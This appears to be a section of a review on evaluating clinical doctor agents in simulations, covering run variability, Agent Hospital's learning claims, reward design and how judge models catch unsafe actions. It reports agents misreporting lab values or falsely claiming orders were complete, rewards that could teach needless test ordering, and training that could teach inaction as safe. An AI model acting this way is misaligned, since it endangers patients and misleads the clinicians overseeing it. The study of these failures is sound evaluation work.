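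An agent can get the same pass or fail result every time it runs a task, even when its orders vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times with identical inputs and compared the orders as well as the results. They did this at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses. At the higher temperature, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the tasks, and its orders varied between runs for all 43. In 26 of them it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others, and in 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. MedAgentBench still marked all five runs as failures for 22 of the 43 tasks.

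These rates are weak evidence about leading agents because both models were small and compressed, and passed only 18% to 31% of runs. At the lower temperature, neither model changed the clinical content of an order, and most of the differences were in where or how it sent the request. The comparison also counted codes with the same meaning as different if their format differed. But the method would work equally well on stronger models.

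The number of runs also affects such figures. Each extra run raises the chance of seeing at least one difference, so the same agent looks worse over five runs than over three. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which does not automatically rise with more runs. For Llama, this share was 33% at the lower temperature and 78% at the higher one.

Voting across several runs or agents can remove occasional slips, but it preserves any error that most of them share, so it does not necessarily improve care. Liang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on each of 100 cases and took a majority vote on the key decisions, which raised its score only from 67.1% to 67.8%. A panel of five specialist agents scored 68.0%. In one case, three of the five voted to end the treatment of a drowsy two-year-old, while the other two objected that basic resuscitation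 had not started. The majority won, and the child never received the fluids or the bedside blood sugar test on the checklist.

Repeated runs are also too few to rule out rare fatal errors. An agent that makes a fatal error once in 1,000 episodes has about a 19% chance of completing all 1,638 MedSP1000 cases without making one (0.999¹⁶³⁸). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent episodes with no fatal error. Reruns of the same few cases are not independent, because an agent that handles a case safely once is likely to do so again.

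## Claims that doctor agents improve by treating simulated patients

In most of the environments described so far, the doctor agent keeps nothing from one episode to the next, so it doesn't improve with experience. Some researchers let the agent keep something from each episode, such as the case itself, a written rule or a change to the model. The best-known example is Tsinghua University's *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024). The paper claims that its doctor agents gain expertise by treating tens of thousands of simulated patients, without human-labelled data, and that this expertise also applies in the real world.

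### How Agent Hospital makes a patient

Agent Hospital covers 339 diseases in 21 clinical departments. To create a patient, the program starts from the diagnosis and works backwards. For a patient with shingles, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks up shingles in a knowledge base compiled from Baidu's health encyclopedia.
2. A language model writes the patient's name, sex and age. Shingles is more common over the age of 50, so the model might make him 55.
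3. The model adds a medical history that fits, such as chickenpox.
4. It writes the symptoms, such as red, painful, blistered skin.
5. It writes the examination reports.
6. A quality-control agent checks the patient against the knowledge base.

The program assigns each patient's disease, so nobody has to label the case with the correct diagnosis. It can also generate as many patients as the researchers' budget allows.

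### What the doctor agent keeps

Li and colleagues store everything the doctor agent learns in two collections of text and leave its language model unchanged. When the agent makes the right decision, the program adds the case and the answer to the first collection, a case base. When the agent makes the wrong decision, it compares its answer with the correct one and writes a rule to avoid the mistake. It then tries the same patient again with the rule, and adds the rule to the second collection only if it gets the case right.

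Retrying the same patient is a weak check, because a rule that only names the right disease for similar patients would pass. An appendix to the paper describes a stricter version that tests each rule on example cases from medical documents.

When a new patient arrives, a search program finds the most similar stored cases and the most relevant rules, and adds them to the doctor agent's prompt. The prompt also lists the diseases the department treats. Between patients, a language model turns text from medical books into multiple-choice questions and answers and adds them to the case base.

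In the simulation's story, patients who don't recover come back to complain. But the agent learns by comparing its decisions with an answer key, so its progress doesn't show that it can learn from how patients respond to treatment.

### What improved

Li and colleagues gave each department's doctor agent 20,000 patients to learn from, then tested it on 200 others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
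| Diagnosis, all departments | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Diagnosis, respiratory | 63.5% | 92.0% |
| Diagnosis, cardiology | 68.0% | 93.5% |
| Choice of examination, all departments | 66.1% | 98.8% |
| Choice of examination, psychiatry | 23.5% | 99.5% |

In a longer run, the respiratory doctor agent treated 50,000 patients. Its accuracy started at about 66%, then rose quickly over the first 10,000 patients and more slowly after that.

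The most striking result is for rheumatic heart disease, where accuracy with GPT-3.5 rose from 9% to 82%. These percentages probably come from very few patients. An average department has about 16 diseases, so 200 test patients would include about 12 with each disease. Getting 1 of 11 patients right before learning and 9 of 11 afterwards would produce the same percentages.

### Three things the agent could have learned

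The improvement could come from three kinds of learning, which differ in how useful they would be outside the simulation.

| What the agent learns | Example | Where it should still help |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the simulator | The program's shingles patients tend to have the same few symptoms and test results | Other patients from the same program |
| Medical knowledge | Methimazole treats the cause of an overactive thyroid, while propranolol only relieves the symptoms | Exam questions and patients from any source |
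| Clinical skill | Asking a patient with chest pain about a rash before ordering a heart scan | Consultations in which the agent has to find the facts itself |

The tests in the simulated hospital can't distinguish medical knowledge from memory of the simulator. None of the 200 test patients appeared in training, but the same program generated both groups from the same encyclopedia entries. If diseases are evenly spread, the 20,000 training patients include more than 1,200 with each disease, so the search program can probably find several stored patients who closely resemble each test patient, with the correct diagnosis attached.

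A simple control would copy the diagnosis of the most similar stored patient without using a language model. If it also scored close to 95%, the test would show little about medical judgement.

The psychiatry result suggests that the agent learned at least some patterns specific to the simulator. An examination counts as correct if it matches the one specified in the generated case. The agent chose the expected examination 23.5% of the time at first and 99.5% of the time later, but it may have learned which examinations the simulator's cases specify rather than how to examine psychiatric patients.

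These tests also provide little evidence about clinical skill. The prompt already contains the patient's history and symptoms and, for the diagnosis task, the examination results. Unlike in AgentClinic or MedEvoEval, the agent doesn't have to decide what to ask.

### Exam questions as the real world

Li and colleagues' evidence that the agents' gains carry over to the real world comes from US licensing-exam questions in MedQA. People outside the project wrote these questions, so a gain on them can't come only from memorizing the simulator.

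| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.3% | 88.2% | 95.1% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 64.0% | 90.4% | not given |
| Medprompt, the best rival method | 73.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Agent Hospital's method | 74.3% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

With GPT-4o, Agent Hospital's method scored 4.0 points higher than the model alone. Telling the model to reason step by step, without any simulated patients, raised its score by 2.2 points. Agent Hospital's doctors also reason in steps, so the stored cases and rules may account for less than half of the method's gain.

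The lead over Medprompt is 0.7 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,273 questions, which would make the difference nine questions. It would be statistically significant only if the two methods gave different results on fewer than about 20 questions, which is unlikely for methods this different.

The remaining gain may not come from treating patients either, because the case base also contains multiple-choice questions made from medical books, in the same format as the exam. Li and colleagues tested the case base and the rules separately and found that both helped, but this doesn't separate the effect of the book questions from that of the treated patients. Running the exam with only the book questions in memory would show how much they contribute.

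Accuracy on respiratory exam questions generally rose as the agent treated more simulated respiratory patients, which is the best evidence offered that the patients matter. This suggests that some medical knowledge carried over to the exam, but it doesn't show an improvement in clinical skill, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts that a doctor would have to gather.

The gain also shrinks with better models, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to about 1 point for o1-preview. This is partly because better models make fewer errors, but the method also corrected a smaller share of their errors (22% for o1-preview, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5). The memory may mostly supply knowledge that newer models already have.

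### Seeing the same patients again

MedEvoEval, which Zhang published in June 2026, provides a more controlled test. Qwen-Turbo played the doctor in the same 500 cases four times. On the first pass, it had no memory. On the second, it started with an empty memory, and after each case a manager agent that had the correct answer added short rules to it. A typical rule might be to prioritise an electrocardiogram if chest discomfort worsens with exertion. Before each decision, a search program added up to three relevant rules to the doctor agent's prompt. The agent kept its accumulated memory for the third and fourth passes.

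Zhang then tested the agent on 200 held-out cases, once without memory and once with the memory from the 500 cases.

| Cases | Memory at the start | Exactly correct | Quality of the answer (0 to 1) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, first pass | Off | 9.2% | 0.246 | 6.13 |
| 500, second pass | Empty | 13.6% | 0.261 | 6.32 |
| 500, third pass | Rules from one pass | 27.6% | 0.377 | 5.70 |
| 500, fourth pass | Rules from two passes | 34.2% | 0.430 | 5.38 |
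| 200 held-out | Off | 26.0% | 0.335 | 6.65 |
| 200 held-out | Rules from all passes | 29.5% | 0.385 | 5.73 |

The share of exactly correct diagnoses rose by 25 points on the repeated cases but only 3.5 points on the held-out cases, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 10.5. After correction for the seven measures tested, the only significant improvements were a decrease of 0.915 in the number of turns the agent took and an increase of 0.0483 in its utility, which combines the quality of the answer with the turns and tests used.

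The difference between the two gains comes mainly from the agent seeing the same patients again. On the second pass, the agent's memory was growing, but for nearly every patient it saw, the memory did not yet contain a rule about that patient. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points, close to the gain on the held-out cases. It then doubled on the third pass, when the same patients returned. By then the memory contained rules about each of them, written by a manager that had the correct diagnosis, and retrieving one of those rules is more like remembering an answer than diagnosing a patient.

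If the agent had become steadily better at treating new patients, its advantage over the version without memory should have grown during the second pass. It grew only from 0.008 in the first 100 cases to 0.021 in the last 100, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. This increase may slightly overstate the agent's improvement on new patients, because some case content repeats in the stream.

About 0.030 of the significant 0.048 gain in utility comes from better answers, and 0.018 comes from fewer turns. The improvement in answer quality was not significant by itself after correction, so the clearest result is that the agent reached its answers in fewer turns.

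The held-out test favours the memory in two ways. Its cases come from the same collection of Chinese exam questions as the 500 training cases, and the manager kept writing new rules during the test, so an agent treating later patients could use rules learned from earlier ones. A harder test of transfer would freeze the memory beforehand and use cases from another source.

This kind of memory could still be useful. The interval includes a gain of 10 points in accuracy, and a more capable model might write or use the rules better than Qwen-Turbo. Zhang also found no clear sign that later learning damaged performance on earlier cases. When the final agent retried 450 of them, its quality score was 0.009 lower than on the first attempt, a difference well within what chance could produce.

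### Memory in newer simulations

MedAgentSim, from 2025, uses a similar approach. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), it combines a doctor, a patient and a tool agent, and Zhang notes that it also stores experience for later cases. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) adds that people can interact directly with its agents. If a person played the patient, researchers could check whether learning from simulated patients also improved the doctor agent's performance when no language model wrote the patient's part.

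In *OpenHospital* (2026), the doctor agents' diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training. The precision of their test orders rose from 45.1% to 61.3%, and the agents used less computation. Agreement between their treatment plans and the reference rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%. These gains are smaller than Agent Hospital's, but they may still partly reflect the agents learning how the environment works.

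DxEvolve, described in *Emulating clinician cognition via self-evolving deep clinical research* (2026), has a stronger design. It gathers evidence step by step and saves reusable pieces of diagnostic experience. Zhang reports that its developers tested it on held-out cases and on external cohorts, which are groups of patients from outside the development data. Another hospital may have different patients, test names and recording habits, so memorising quirks of the original data should help much less there. A gain on an external cohort is therefore better evidence of medical knowledge than a gain on more patients from the same generator.

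### Using the score to train the model

Unlike storing rules, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. The rule that sets the reward is therefore especially important, because the model learns to do whatever raises the reward.

ClinVerse rewards the doctor agent for how much of the patient's hidden information it obtains, how many of the documented tests it retrieves, and how closely its diagnosis matches the hospital's code. Chen and colleagues tried nine methods of learning from the scored episodes, and all nine improved diagnosis within ClinVerse.

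The reward for retrieving tests could teach bad habits. It is the share of the tests in the patient's record that the agent obtained:

Test coverage = documented tests obtained / documented tests available

Suppose a patient's record contains ten tests and three are enough for the diagnosis. An agent that orders only those three gets a coverage of 0.3, while one that orders all ten gets 1.0, even if it also orders five tests that the hospital never ran. Chen and colleagues find that collecting more information doesn't necessarily improve the diagnosis. A reward for coverage could therefore train an agent to order more tests without improving its diagnoses, unless the reward for diagnosis or a limit on turns prevents this.

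ClinVerse draws its patients from real records, which reduces one risk that Agent Hospital has. But a model predicts some of the test results in ClinVerse, and an agent that practises on thousands of these predictions may learn the model's errors too.

### An agent that learns to write its own instructions

Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalRSI*, train a model and its written guidance together. They apply this to record tasks, including those in MedAgentBench. One model plays two roles, the Solver and the Improver:

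1. The Solver attempts a group of similar tasks, such as checking patients' magnesium levels and ordering a replacement if they are low.
2. The Improver reads some of the failed and successful attempts, without seeing the correct answers. It writes several candidate instructions or tools.
3. The Solver tries the tasks again with each candidate.
4. Each candidate's reward depends on how much it raised the Solver's score compared with having no such help.
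5. Training updates the model in both roles, and the program stores the best candidate for each kind of task.

For example, the Solver might use a magnesium result from three days ago when the task requires one from the past 24 hours. The Improver could write an instruction to check the result's time first. Once the Solver has learned to do that, it may next get the dose wrong, and the same instruction no longer helps.

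Measuring the change in score matters because many of the instructions made the agent worse. In a preliminary experiment, 29% of those written in the first five rounds did so, as did 16% of those written in the last five. Agent Hospital's basic check, which retries one patient, could miss a harmful rule because the rule can fix that patient's case and cause errors in others.

The reward also gives equal weight to two groups, the patients who need an order and those who don't. Suppose eight patients need no magnesium and two do, and an instruction to order it less often raises the average score of the eight by 0.25 but lowers that of the two by 0.50. A plain average over all ten patients would rise by 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. With equal weights for the two groups, the result is (0.25 − 0.50)/2 = −0.125, so the harmful instruction gets a negative reward.

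The instructions also helped the model learn from tasks it had never solved. If every attempt fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has no successful example to reinforce. With reinforcement learning alone, 19% of the training tasks remained unsolved after eight attempts in the final round, compared with 3% when the agent also wrote instructions from its failures.

On MedAgentBench, a small model solved 51.6% of the tasks with guidance from a leading commercial model and 61.2% with guidance from another small model trained on the first model's results. This is good evidence that practice can teach a model to write better guidance for these tasks, but some of the gain may come from learning MedAgentBench's ten templates or the conventions of its checker. Wang and colleagues also report that the learning transfers to unfamiliar tasks, other language models and other databases, which matters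 more for a hospital than the score on the original tasks.

### A sealed test of learned guidance

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses*, tested a simpler method in traditional Chinese medicine, where doctors identify a pattern of findings, called a "syndrome", and base treatment on it. Their agent, TCM-SEA, sees patients whose first treatment failed. It edits a short document of clinical guidance after reading an expert's analysis of each failed case, but its language model stays the same.

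The program accepts an edit only if the agent's score rises on at least one of two sets of cases and doesn't fall on the other. Over nine rounds it accepted two edits. On 141 test cases that played no part in choosing the edits, the overall score rose from 61.8 to 65.5. A version that learned only which parts of its answers were wrong reached 64.8, so the experts' explanations added little.

One of the two edits was an instruction to convert treatment terms into standard names. The benchmark credits the main treatment principle only if the agent's first choice exactly matches an item on a fixed list, so some of the gain may come from learning the wording the test requires, even though the test cases were new. A physician can find such an edit by reading the guidance, which is only a few lines long. Finding it would be much harder if the learning had changed the model's parameters.

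### From simulated practice to a clinic

None of the tests in Agent Hospital involves a real patient. The Decoder's *Agent Hospital lets medical AI learn by treating thousands of sim patients* reports that the system would not treat real people for now, and that the researchers planned to add more diseases and departments. The article covers only the original system, and a successor may have entered clinical use since. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their doctor agents recommend only high-level treatment plans and can't consult doctors from other departments.

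Training an agent in a real hospital would be harder than deploying one that has already been trained. The simulation gives the agent the correct answer after every patient, but Li and colleagues point out that human doctors often don't find out whether a treatment worked, because many patients never report back. An agent learning in a real hospital might therefore store a wrong diagnosis as a success and use it as an example for later patients.

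More practice can also make an agent worse. In Agent Hospital, the cardiology agent's accuracy dropped markedly between its 12,000th and 14,000th patients, perhaps because it had stored unhelpful rules. A hospital that let an agent keep learning would have to retest it regularly on cases kept out of its memory, and be able to restore an earlier version if its performance fell.

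## Unsafe actions that the environments expose

A drop in an agent's accuracy means it is making more mistakes, but doesn't show whether those mistakes could hurt anyone. An unsafe clinical action is something an agent does, or fails to do, that could plausibly harm the patient, given the information available at the time. A decision that turns out badly isn't unsafe if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

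| Kind | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful order | Ordering 300 mEq of potassium instead of 30 | Too much potassium can stop the heart |
| Omitted urgent step | Ordering no ECG for a patient with new chest pain at rest | A heart attack goes untreated |
| Missed contraindication | Giving a blood thinner to a patient who may have a torn aorta | Fatal bleeding |
| Stopping the work-up too early | Blaming a strained muscle for unexplained chest pain and sending the patient home | The patient gets worse with nobody watching |
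| Needless invasive test | Passing a catheter into the heart arteries of a stable patient with no high-risk findings | Bleeding or a damaged artery, with no benefit |
| Invented finding | Reporting a normal potassium level when the record shows a low one | Nobody replaces the potassium |
| Unrequested change to the record | Entering one patient's order in another patient's chart | The second patient gets a drug they don't need |

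These kinds overlap, since the blood thinner is also a harmful order. Skipping a test that a guideline recommends is unsafe only if the delay could harm the patient.

### Error, severity and probability

An error is a departure from acceptable care. Severity is how bad the resulting harm would be, and probability is how likely that harm is. An unnecessary blood test is an error but seldom hurts anyone, and a correct decision to operate can still carry a serious risk.

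*DischargeBench* makes a similar distinction for discharge advice. If an agent tells a patient to watch for fever after surgery and the discharge note never mentions fever, the advice is unsupported but sensible, so it doesn't count as harm. Dangerous advice counts as a "wrong instruction" if it contradicts the note and as "unsafe advice" if the note doesn't address the subject.

We can compare agents by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity and adding up the results. In an invented example, two agents each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly.

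| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 90 |
| Errors | 20 needless blood tests | 2 blood thinners for patients with a bleeding ulcer |
| Probability of harm per error | 10% (a bruise) | 30% (a major bleed) |
| Severity | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0.3 × 100 = 60 |

Agent A makes ten times as many errors as Agent B, but Agent B's expected harm is 30 times as high. The severity weights are a value judgement, although they hardly affect the ranking here, because Agent B is worse as long as a major bleed counts for more than about three bruises.

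Studies of doctor agents usually report errors or severity, because nobody knows the probabilities well enough to do this sum.

### Right diagnosis, unsafe route

The most detailed audit of harm along a trajectory is *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, in which Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases step by step. They used 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark covering several specialties. The audit works as follows:

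1. A program divides each case into checkpoints, usually one for each day with new results. It hides the doctors' own assessments and plans.
2. At each checkpoint, the AI system sees the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions. It gives a working diagnosis and recommends tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.
3. A judge model splits the decision into parts and rates each part twice. Validity runs from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).
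4. The whole decision takes the lowest validity and the highest harm of any part. A harm rating of 2 or more makes it "potentially unsafe".
5. Clinicians rate a sample of complete trajectories, and Chen and colleagues use these ratings to correct the judge's overall rates.

The judge and the clinicians know the patient's final diagnosis, but they are told to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time. As in ClinEnv, a test that the hospital never ran returns no result.

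Clinicians rated 300 trajectories containing 1,372 decisions. The percentages below cover only trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories rated by clinicians | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| At least one potentially unsafe decision on the way | 55.2% (43–67%) | 76.2% (60–88%) | 39.6% (26–55%) |
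| At least one unacceptable decision on the way | 24.8% (16–37%) | 51.0% (35–67%) | 24.3% (19–32%) |

Many of the potentially unsafe decisions were defensible choices that carried some risk, so the 55.2% is not a rate of clear mistakes. Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of the hospital trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

A correct diagnosis was also fairly easy to reach in the hospital cases. In 79 of the 96, the admission note included the diagnosis from the outpatient referral, which helped the systems name the disease more than it helped them manage it.

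The most common failure that clinicians identified in the hospital cases was omitting an urgent action (42%), followed by stopping the diagnostic process too early (15%). The share of decisions they considered potentially unsafe rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge.

Agents have more chances to make an unsafe decision during longer stays, which may partly explain why the short ASCENT cases had the lowest rate. But length can't explain all the unsafe decisions, because 40.5% of the hospital trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis already contained a potentially unsafe decision within the first two non-final checkpoints.

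### The results by model

The figures for individual models on the hospital cases come from the judge, which was harsher than the clinicians. The last three columns cover only trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

| Model | Acceptable diagnosis | Potentially unsafe decision | Unacceptable decision | Severe potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 43.3% of 90 | 6.7% | 2.2% |
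| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.7% | 73.0% of 74 | 37.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 91.4% of 81 | 67.9% | 49.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 90.4% of 73 | 63.0% | 45.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.7% | 100% of 52 | 96.2% | 78.8% |

Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also took an unsafe route more often, so choosing between them by diagnostic accuracy alone would favour the less safe model. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, was hardly any safer than the original.

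GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the others. The judge rated 43.3% of its routes potentially unsafe, and correction with the clinicians' ratings lowers that to 35.2%. If we count harm only from parts of a decision that the judge considered unacceptable, the judge's figure falls from 43.3% to 6.7%. Most of the model's apparent danger therefore came from defensible decisions, and it is debatable whether those should count against it.

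Adding agents did not obviously make decisions safer. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on half of the hospital cases as a team of three specialists, a critic and a lead physician. The judge found a potentially unsafe decision in 51.2% of the 41 team trajectories that reached an acceptable diagnosis.

### Who decides what is harmful

Across all three sources, the judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings, so using the judge alone would have more than doubled the estimated rate. Agreement between the two was low (Cohen's kappa 0.21). When the judge gave its highest harm rating, the clinicians gave a lower one 71% of the time.

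The clinicians also disagreed with each other. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm was just 0.16 on a similar scale. In the main study, three annotators rated each decision, and their median rating became the reference. If they differed widely or one disputed a critical action, one of three senior physicians decided instead. The senior physicians are also authors of the study and helped define its criteria. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than the judge's, but another panel could well have produced a different rate.

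### Counts from other environments

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department where an agent can search records, place orders, and discharge or transfer patients. Its 195 tasks have 2,255 criteria, 515 of them safety-critical. Missing even one safety-critical criterion cancels the run's reward.

*Doctorina MedBench* scores safety separately, as pass or fail. Each case can list critical conditions that the treatment must not violate. A judge model marks each condition as satisfied, failed or not applicable, and one failed condition fails the case. The benchmark compares its developer's own system with GPT-5, which received only a brief instruction to act as a doctor and make a diagnosis.

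*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) ran two open-weight models on the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench and 15 new ones. A program checked whether the models had the right patient, looked up the necessary lab results, calculated the dose correctly and reported their actions truthfully.

| Study and system | What counts as unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Missing at least one safety-critical criterion | 27.5% of 585 runs |
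| Dent, GPT-5.4 | The same | 34.0% of 585 runs |
| Ghafouri, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B | Breaking at least one of the program's rules | 25% of 1,260 runs |
| *Doctorina MedBench*, GPT-5 | Violating at least one critical condition | 3 of 254 cases (1.2%) |
| *Doctorina MedBench*, Doctorina | The same | 1 of 254 cases (0.4%) |

All of these rates come from programs or judge models rather than from clinicians reviewing the runs. They also measure different things, so the low figures for Doctorina MedBench don't show that its systems are safer. Dent's safety-critical criteria include checking an insurer's prior authorisation and explicitly acknowledging the US law on emergency treatment. Missing one of these could cause trouble for a hospital without putting the patient in immediate danger.

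In Doctorina MedBench, an agent that says little has few chances to fail the safety check, because the judge marks a condition as failed only if the conversation explicitly violates it. GPT-5 mostly answered right after the patient's opening statement and scored only 37.6% for treatment, yet it passed the safety check in 98.8% of cases.

The difference between one failure and three is also too small to rank the two systems. Doctorina's system failed to finish six of the 261 cases attempted, and the comparison leaves those cases out. Its developers ran each case once, and no independent physician checked the judge's marks.

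Dent found a similar weakness in criteria that forbid an action. In a pilot of 60 runs on tasks that tested restraint, agents met about 93% of these criteria. Training on such criteria could teach a model that doing nothing is safe. *First, do NOHARM*, which uses fixed consultation cases, addresses this by calculating the harm of doing nothing as a baseline for comparison. An agent that avoids every dangerous drug but also withholds urgent treatment can score badly.

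### Planting errors to test the judge

To find out which errors a judge misses, Ghafouri made 416 copies from 193 correct MedAgentBench trajectories and planted one error in each copy. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies without knowing which was which. The table shows how often MedAgentBench's own grader and a majority of the judges, shown the full trajectory, caught some of these errors.

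| Planted error | Copies | MedAgentBench's grader | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check before an order | 38 | 0% | 95% |
| False claim that an order is complete | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 35% |

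The grader missed every skipped laboratory check because it evaluates only the answer and the order, not how the agent reached them. An agent that orders potassium without checking the level can be right by luck, but the next patient may have a normal level and not need it.

Misreported values were the hardest errors for the judges to catch. In nine of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge identified a contradiction between the reported value and the record but still labelled the trajectory safe. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting these errors, perhaps because a confident explanation is persuasive.

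A majority vote can also hide one judge's dangerous weakness. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

The information a judge receives matters more than its instructions. Judges that saw only the task and final answer flagged 56% of the correct trajectories and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. A majority vote of fully informed judges, combined with Ghafouri's rule-checking program, caught 97% of the planted errors.

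Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contain an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, because it wrongly flags about 3% of correct runs and there are 99 correct runs for every faulty one. The planted errors are simpler than many real ones, and Ghafouri assigned their severity by fixed rules without a clinician's review.

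Judges can also credit agents with safety steps the agents never took. When Dent used a program to recheck 44 criteria against the log of actions, 73% of its disagreements with the judge were cases where the judge had passed an agent by citing an action that wasn't in the log. Some of HealthCraft's failure rates may therefore be too low, unlike Chen and colleagues' uncorrected rates, which were too high.

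### How the test can create unsafe actions

The prompt can also raise the rate of potentially unsafe decisions. Chen and colleagues' prompt asks for tests, treatment and a disposition at every checkpoint, so a system may recommend something where a doctor would wait. The riskiest part of a decision determines its overall rating, so each extra recommendation adds another chance of an unsafe rating. If a decision has ten parts, each with an independent 3% chance of being potentially unsafe, about 26% of decisions will be potentially unsafe (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Running the same cases with an explicit option to wait would show how much this requirement contributes.

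The timing of information also has a large effect. Chen and colleagues repeated the hospital cases with every test result from the stay, including those from later days, available at each checkpoint. By the judge's ratings, the share of trajectories with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%, while the share with an acceptable final diagnosis hardly changed. In about half of the intermediate decisions, the systems relied on results that did not yet exist. A benchmark that supplies the whole record and asks what to do on the first day can therefore make a system look reckless because of the benchmark's design.

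Software faults can have similar effects. Dent fixed six bugs in HealthCraft between early pilots and the final version, and the model that had looked weaker outperformed the other.

### What zero harms can prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a single harmful action. Its true rate of harm could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time comes from

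(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, that still allows for up to 1,000 harmful actions.

The numerator rises with each harm observed. It is about 4.7 for one harm and 7.8 for three. The upper limits for the two systems in Doctorina MedBench are therefore about 1.9% and 3%, even if every case was marked correctly.

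Reruns of the same case are not independent, so 300 runs of 100 cases, three per case, could give a limit closer to 3/100, or 3%. HealthCraft's 585 runs per model are three attempts at each of 195 tasks, so they provide less evidence about rare dangers than 585 separate tasks would.

The rule also assumes that the judge detects every harm. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). With the 35% detection rate for misreported values, 300 runs with no detected harm would rule out only rates above about 2.9%. The limit also applies only to patients like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a dangerous drug interaction that never came up.

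### Whether anyone would catch the error

In most of these tests, a harmful order does not change what happens next. Chen and colleagues' replay, for example, continues with what the hospital actually did. Researchers can count the dangerous orders in such tests but cannot tell how many a pharmacist, a nurse or an automatic alert would stop.

Human checks do not stop every harmful recommendation. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an AI system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. If the same share of Agent B's blood thinners got past human checks, its expected harm would fall from 60 to about 35, still far above Agent A's 2.

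Some errors are probably much easier to catch than others. A pharmacist may notice a tenfold dose, but a missing order leaves nothing to review, and an invented normal result looks like a real one. The omissions that were most common in Chen and colleagues' audit may therefore be among the errors that a hospital's usual checks are least likely to catch.

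## How far scores predict real care

Among other things, a simulator score does not show whether a pharmacist would catch an agent's mistake. The score predicts real care only if four links between the simulation and the patient hold.

| Link | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The simulated task makes the same demands as the real one | Put real people in the patient's place and compare the conversations |
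| Measurement | A higher score means more clinical skill | Have clinicians who examined the patient judge the same care |
| Ranking | The system that does better in simulation also does better with patients | Run several systems in both settings and compare the order |
| Benefit | More skill leaves patients healthier | Assign patients or clinicians at random and follow the patients' health |

Few studies include enough systems to test whether they rank in the same order in a simulator as in the clinic. With three systems, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and with five, one time in 120. Tests on exam questions, like the one in *Agent Hospital*, involve no patients, and exam scores only weakly predict scores even in AgentClinic, which is itself a simulation.

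### Simulated users and real ones

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated and real users directly. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

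The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. They collected 600 responses in each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the participant.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
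| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People without a language model chose the right action about as often as people who used one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

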